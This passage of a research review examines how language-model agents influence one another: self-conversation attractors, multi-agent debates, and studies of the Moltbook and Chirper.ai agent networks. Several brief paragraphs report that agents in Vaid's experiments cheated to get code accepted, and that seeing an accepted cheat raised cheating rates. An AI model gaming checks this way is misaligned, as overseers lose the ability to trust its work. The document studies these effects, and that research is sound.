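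Anthropic calls this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the drift to each copy returning a slightly stronger version of what it has just read, which later researchers summarise as the amplification of small biases. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the tone would be 1.4 times as strong after seven messages and nearly 19 times as strong after 60. Exact mirroring would leave the tone unchanged, so this explanation requires both imitation and a bias that the copies share. Persuasion cannot explain the drift,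 because neither copy starts with an opinion that the other lacks.

Where conversations end up depends on the model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual state within the first half, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

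Models from the same company differ too. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and 35% of Claude Opus 4's. The Opus 4 figure can be much lower than the earlier 90–100% because it counts only the main topic. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and 55% ended in coherent loops of discussion about the conversation itself.

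### Copying a role, a habit or an opinion

A role determines whose interests an agent serves. A sale needs two different roles, so if the buyer takes on the seller's role, nobody represents the buyer. Copying an opinion doesn't cause this problem, because two agents can agree and still each do their job. An agent can also pick up a habit, meaning a way of acting or writing, without changing its role or opinions. For example, Vaid's agents were still trying to get their own code accepted when they cheated.

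In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured habits and opinions in the same conversations. Two agents debated one of 20 contested topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. When both agents ran on the same model, their messages ended in a region of the embedding map specific to that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend.

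When agents running on different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than the messages those two models wrote when each debated a copy of itself. Results for individual pairs ranged from a 68% reduction in distance to a slight increase. Another measure tracks how far a model moves toward its partner, from 0 if it ends where it would have without the partner to 1 if it ends where the partner would have. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.27.

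The second measure exaggerates influence. Each run's random quirks put its end point further from everything else than the model's typical end point is. A new run without those quirks counts as a move towards the partner, even if the partner had no effect. The difference between the two models' scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

Agents clearly picked up their partners' style. Those talking to Claude Haiku 4.5 commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does, and those talking to GPT-4o mini became more flattering. Styles could spread the same way on open platforms such as Moltbook, a social network of AI agents.

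Opinions did not follow this pattern. Agents running on Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were on, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok agents' messages became more similar, but their stated positions stayed apart.

Agents may also keep a habit only while the text that carries it stays in their context. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On that problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 7 percentage points (39% against 32%).

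## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a website where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people may only read. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit, with thousands of topical forums called submolts. In the experiments described so far, researchers chose each agent's model, prompt and partners. On Moltbook, each agent's owner picks the model and writes the prompt, and no researcher decides who talks to whom. The site therefore gives some idea of whether agents influence one another outside the laboratory.

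Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a user built it by modifying Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Republic World's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026) reported on 10 March that Meta had bought Moltbook and was bringing the site's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, into its AI research division.

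Agents were still posting in mid-June, when Lai, Woemmel and colleagues finished collecting data for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, reports over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

Owners can steer their agents as much as they like. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of agents whose posts were unusually distinctive. Fifty had changed their agent's set-up, and 35 made changes at least weekly. Owners of more ordinary agents may interfere less. One man the researchers interviewed noticed that his agent was "always responding to the same stuff" and widened its subject from affordable food to finance. Someone who saw only the posts might have thought that other agents had caused the change.

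Much of the content is commands to create digital tokens rather than conversation. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that these commands, mostly under a scheme called MBC-20, made up 62.8% of 2.19 million posts over 61 days.

### A steady average of varied posts

The most direct study of influence on the site is Li, Li and Zhou's *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). They analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, from the launch to 8 February. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents.

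The researchers converted every post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averaged each day's embeddings to get that day's centre, $c_t$. They compared centres by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Within days of the launch, the centres of different days had a similarity close to 1, but the similarity between individual posts stayed low.

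These two results fit together. The embedding model gives every list a length of 1, so the average similarity between a post from day $i$ and a post from day $j$ is

$$\bar{s}_{ij} = \lVert c_i \rVert\,\lVert c_j \rVert\,\cos(c_i, c_j)$$

The vectors of varied posts partly cancel out when averaged, so their centre is short. If two sets of posts have centres of length 0.4 with a similarity of 0.99, the average similarity between a post from one set and a post from the other is only about 0.16.

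A steady centre is also weak evidence of a shared culture, because with tens of thousands of posts a day, the average would hardly move even if every agent ignored the others and kept to its own subject. Posts gathering into ever tighter clusters would be a better sign of convergence. Li, Li and Zhou measured how similar each post was to its ten nearest neighbours from the same day. This similarity rose for about three days and then levelled off.

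Posts on Moltbook are varied for language models, but less varied than people's posts on Reddit. Lai and colleagues found that the posts an agent wrote in a week were 0.49 apart on average, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user. Two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart on the same scale.

### Three tests of influence on an agent

Li, Li and Zhou then tested whether individual agents changed in response to the others.

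**Movement towards the group.** For each agent with at least ten posts, they computed one centre for the first half of its posts and another for the second half. With $c_{\text{all}}$ for the centre of all posts on the site, the agent's movement is

$$\Delta S = \cos(c_{\text{late}}, c_{\text{all}}) - \cos(c_{\text{early}}, c_{\text{all}})$$

A positive value means the agent moved towards the group. The values centred on zero, so agents moved away about as often as they moved closer. The agents also did not share any other direction of change. But the test would miss an agent that picked up the habits of one small submolt while moving away from the centre of the whole site.

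**Response to votes.** The researchers split each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts. In each block they found the centres of the top 30% and the bottom 30% of posts by votes, then checked whether the next block lay closer to the top centre and further from the bottom one. If the distance to the popular posts falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the distance to the unpopular ones rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the agent's net progress is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

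For comparison, they shuffled the votes among the posts in each block and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and nearly matched the shuffled ones. Agents therefore showed no sign of learning what was popular, though many may have had little to learn from. The median post score over the site's first 100 days was 0, and if most posts in a block have the same score, the division into popular and unpopular is arbitrary.

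**Similarity before and after a comment.** When an agent commented on a post, the researchers took, for example, the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment and the 20 after. They calculated each set's average similarity to the post it had commented on, then subtracted the earlier set's average from the later set's. They repeated this with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

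In this invented case, an agent that usually writes about gardening comments on a post about encryption:

| Compared with | 20 posts before | 20 posts after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The post it commented on | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| A random post from that day | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.08 |

The agent moved 0.10 closer to the post it commented on, but it also moved 0.08 closer to a post it never answered, perhaps because the whole site was discussing security that week. Only the remaining 0.02 could reflect influence from the exchange. In the real data, the changes centred on zero both for posts that agents had commented on and for random posts.

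This is good evidence against a large and lasting effect, but a brief one could go undetected. If the first post after the comment is 0.60 more similar to the encryption post and the other 19 are unchanged, the average rises by only 0.03. The test also includes only very active agents, because an agent needs 40 posts to fill both blocks of 20 and the average poster wrote about seven in the whole period. Three automated accounts wrote roughly a quarter of all comments, and they could dominate the result if they also posted enough to qualify.

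### Community norms and drifting personas

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe agents on the same site as more social. They followed 148,335 agents to the end of February and report that agents adopt community norms and respond to rewards.

To identify norms, similar posts were grouped within each of 189 submolts, and a language model judged whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a recognisable pattern. In 130 submolts, at least one group did. Agents also objected to violations. Of 886 posts that discussed the token messages in submolts meant for other subjects, 305 were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

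Agents can share a pattern without having learned it from one another. Their owners may have given them the same instructions, or one model may write the same way for many owners. The token messages are an extreme example because they follow a fixed format that a program can recognise. On 9 February alone, agents posted 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February, so the two studies describe quite different mixtures of content.

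Feng and colleagues studied rewards using 9,214 agents that had public persona descriptions. They measured how similar each agent's posts were to its description before and after its most upvoted post. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of agents drifted away from their persona.

This comparison lacks the shuffled baseline that Li, Li and Zhou used. Agents active for at least a week were already moving away from their descriptions during their first seven days, so some of the fall would probably have occurred without the votes. Splitting each agent's history at a randomly chosen post would show how much of it. Votes may have affected some agents, but the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that agents did not move towards what was popular, because an agent can move away from its description without moving towards other agents.

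### Communities that change by changing members

A forum can become more uniform through turnover, without any member changing or imitating another. Suppose the styles of four agents stand at 0, 4, 5 and 6 on some scale, so that the average distance between two agents is 3.2. If the agent at 0 leaves and a newcomer at 5 joins, the average distance falls to 1.

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a study of 42 submolts over 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 submolts and less alike in eight, and mainly the specialised communities converged. The convergence disappeared when the analysis included only agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks. If agents had been adapting to their community, those with the most time to adapt should have shown it most clearly.

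Newcomers, however, fitted in from the start. The average similarity between an agent's first post and the centre of its chosen submolt was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for another submolt picked at random. Agents that fitted in better stayed slightly longer (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40).

Newcomers' posts must fit in partly because they are on topic. A first post in a cybersecurity forum will resemble other posts about cybersecurity whatever the agent's style. The finding about long-standing members is more informative because arrivals and departures don't affect it.

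It is also unclear how long a community's vocabulary lasts. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports positive correlations, from 0.22 to 0.42, between earlier and later use of 50 common words in each of 20 submolts, but none was significantly higher than in shuffled data.

### A year on Chirper.ai

The best evidence of lasting influence comes from Chirper.ai, an older site that resembles X but whose users are all language-model agents. A person writes a short backstory for each agent, and it then posts and follows others without further direction.

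In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts were similar to their own when the link formed. Such homophily requires no imitation, but linked agents also grew more alike the longer they had been connected, with similarity rising sixfold over a year. The rise also appeared among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so similar backstories cannot explain it. Meanwhile, agents' posts became less similar to their backstories.

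Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the sixfold rise must have started from a low value, below about 0.17. Agents without a link may have become more alike too. The site changed its underlying language models around July 2023, which could have given all its agents a more similar style.

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, dealt with this problem better, though for a single trait. GPT-4o-mini scored each agent's posts every week from 0 for stereotypically masculine language to 100 for stereotypically feminine language. With $X_{i,t}$ for agent $i$'s standardised score in week $t$, and $\bar{X}_{N(i),t-1}$ for the average score a week earlier of the agents it follows, they fitted

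$$X_{i,t} - X_{i,t-1} = \varphi X_{i,t-1} + \gamma \bar{X}_{N(i),t-1} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for each agent's usual style, and $\tau_t$ accounts for anything that shifts all agents in the same week, such as a new language model. The remaining error is $\varepsilon_{i,t}$. A positive $\gamma$ means that an agent moves towards those it follows.

In the first eight weeks, agents preferred to follow others with similar language, but $\gamma$ was close to zero. It was clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48, and even then it was modest. A second method, designed to account for agents choosing whom they follow, showed the same pattern. So agents on an open platform can influence one another's style, but on Chirper.ai this influence took more than half a year to appear.

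### What a shared feed does to wording

Researchers cannot control what agents read in an open network, but Usman and Williamson (2026) did in an experiment reported in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, which used 12 agents per group and six rounds. The agents started with stances evenly spread from strong support to strong opposition on one of four questions about platform policy, such as whether to label AI-made content. In one condition, every agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes from other agents. In the control condition, agents saw only the topic.

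The experiment used seven small open models and ran 448 trials, including some with planted accounts. The feed comparison used 112 pairs of groups, matched on model, topic and random seed. The researchers measured how similar the wording of the final posts was, giving more weight to words that appeared in few posts. On a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, the feed raised similarity by 0.008 for the four smaller models and 0.011 for the three larger ones.

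This is strong evidence of a very small effect. A shared default stance cannot explain the difference, because the control agents never saw one another's posts. The experiment cannot separate the effect of ranking posts from the effect of reading posts.

Opinions changed less consistently. With the smaller models, the feed caused the share of agents that stayed on one designated side of the question to fall by 3.9 percentage points, mostly because of a single Qwen model. With the larger models, the share fell by 1 point, which could be chance. Four planted accounts pushing one argument changed the other agents' opinions no more reliably than a single account did when each agent saw the same number of planted posts.

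### Adapting in a thread and starting afresh

Topic, style, norms and opinions can change separately. An agent may adopt a forum's phrases but keep its own subject, or discuss the same subject as everyone else but disagree with them. Li, Li and Zhou mostly measured what agents wrote about, Fadaei and colleagues measured one aspect of style, and Usman and Williamson measured wording. None of these studies asked agents the same question before and after contact, as researchers do when they track perspectives, so there is little evidence on whether opinions on Moltbook change.

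When agents read each other's posts also matters. The feed experiment put other agents' posts into the prompt just before each agent wrote, and an agent commenting on Moltbook similarly sees the thread when it writes. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. Provocative subjects could explain part of this difference, but the result is consistent with agents taking their tone from what they have just read. Role echoing also occurs within a single conversation.

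An agent may no longer have a thread in its context when it writes its next post. Suppose a Friedkin–Johnsen agent has a persona at 0 and reads a thread at 1, giving the thread a weight of 0.6. Its comment on the thread will be at 0.6, but its next post will be at 0 if only the persona remains in context. A study that measured only comments would therefore find strong influence without detecting that it disappears in later posts.

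### Why differences persist

Agents need memory to carry anything over from one post to the next, but researchers disagree about how much memory the agents on Moltbook and Chirper.ai have. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having memory and Chirper.ai's as lacking it. However, Hashemi and Macy describe a memory of past posts and actions on Chirper.ai, and Li, Han and colleagues see no sign of long-term autobiographical memory on Moltbook. Memory may vary among Moltbook's agents because owners can set them up differently. Comparing agents with and without memory on the same site would therefore be more useful than comparing the two sites.

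The agents also have little repeated contact. In Feng and colleagues' data, only 2.9% of pairs in contact had commented on each other's posts, and conversations rarely went beyond a first reply. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found similarly short threads in the first week. By contrast, an agent in the flower experiment could receive dozens of messages from others, and each one entered its database.

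Differing prompts are another likely cause, since an agent that reads its own instructions before every post has a steady influence that other agents don't share. The evidence for this is weak. Only 5.8% of posts matched their author's public description better than 95% of random pairings did, and chance alone would give 5%. But researchers can see only the public description, not the full prompt, and the many token messages would match almost any persona badly.

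Owners can reduce or increase the variety of their agents' posts. An owner who values consistency may keep an agent on one subject, while one who dislikes repetition may supply new material whenever its posts start to resemble other agents'. Lai and colleagues found that owners of agents with more varied output were more likely to judge them by their originality (69% compared with 39%). Such owners could hide convergence that would otherwise occur, although the survey cannot show whether their efforts caused the variety.

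Finally, convergence may be slow. Lai and colleagues found that the distance between each agent's posts and the most similar posts by others averaged 0.32. Over an agent's first four weeks, this distance fell by 0.0024 a week. At that rate, the fall over the 12 days that Li, Li and Zhou studied would be about 0.004, which is easy to miss. The trend is also uncertain, because a comparison of older and newer agents in the same week gave a smaller figure that could be zero. Each agent's own range narrowed more clearly, by 0.013 a week, as agents repeated themselves more. Only 45% of the agents observed for at least four weeks were moving closer to the others.
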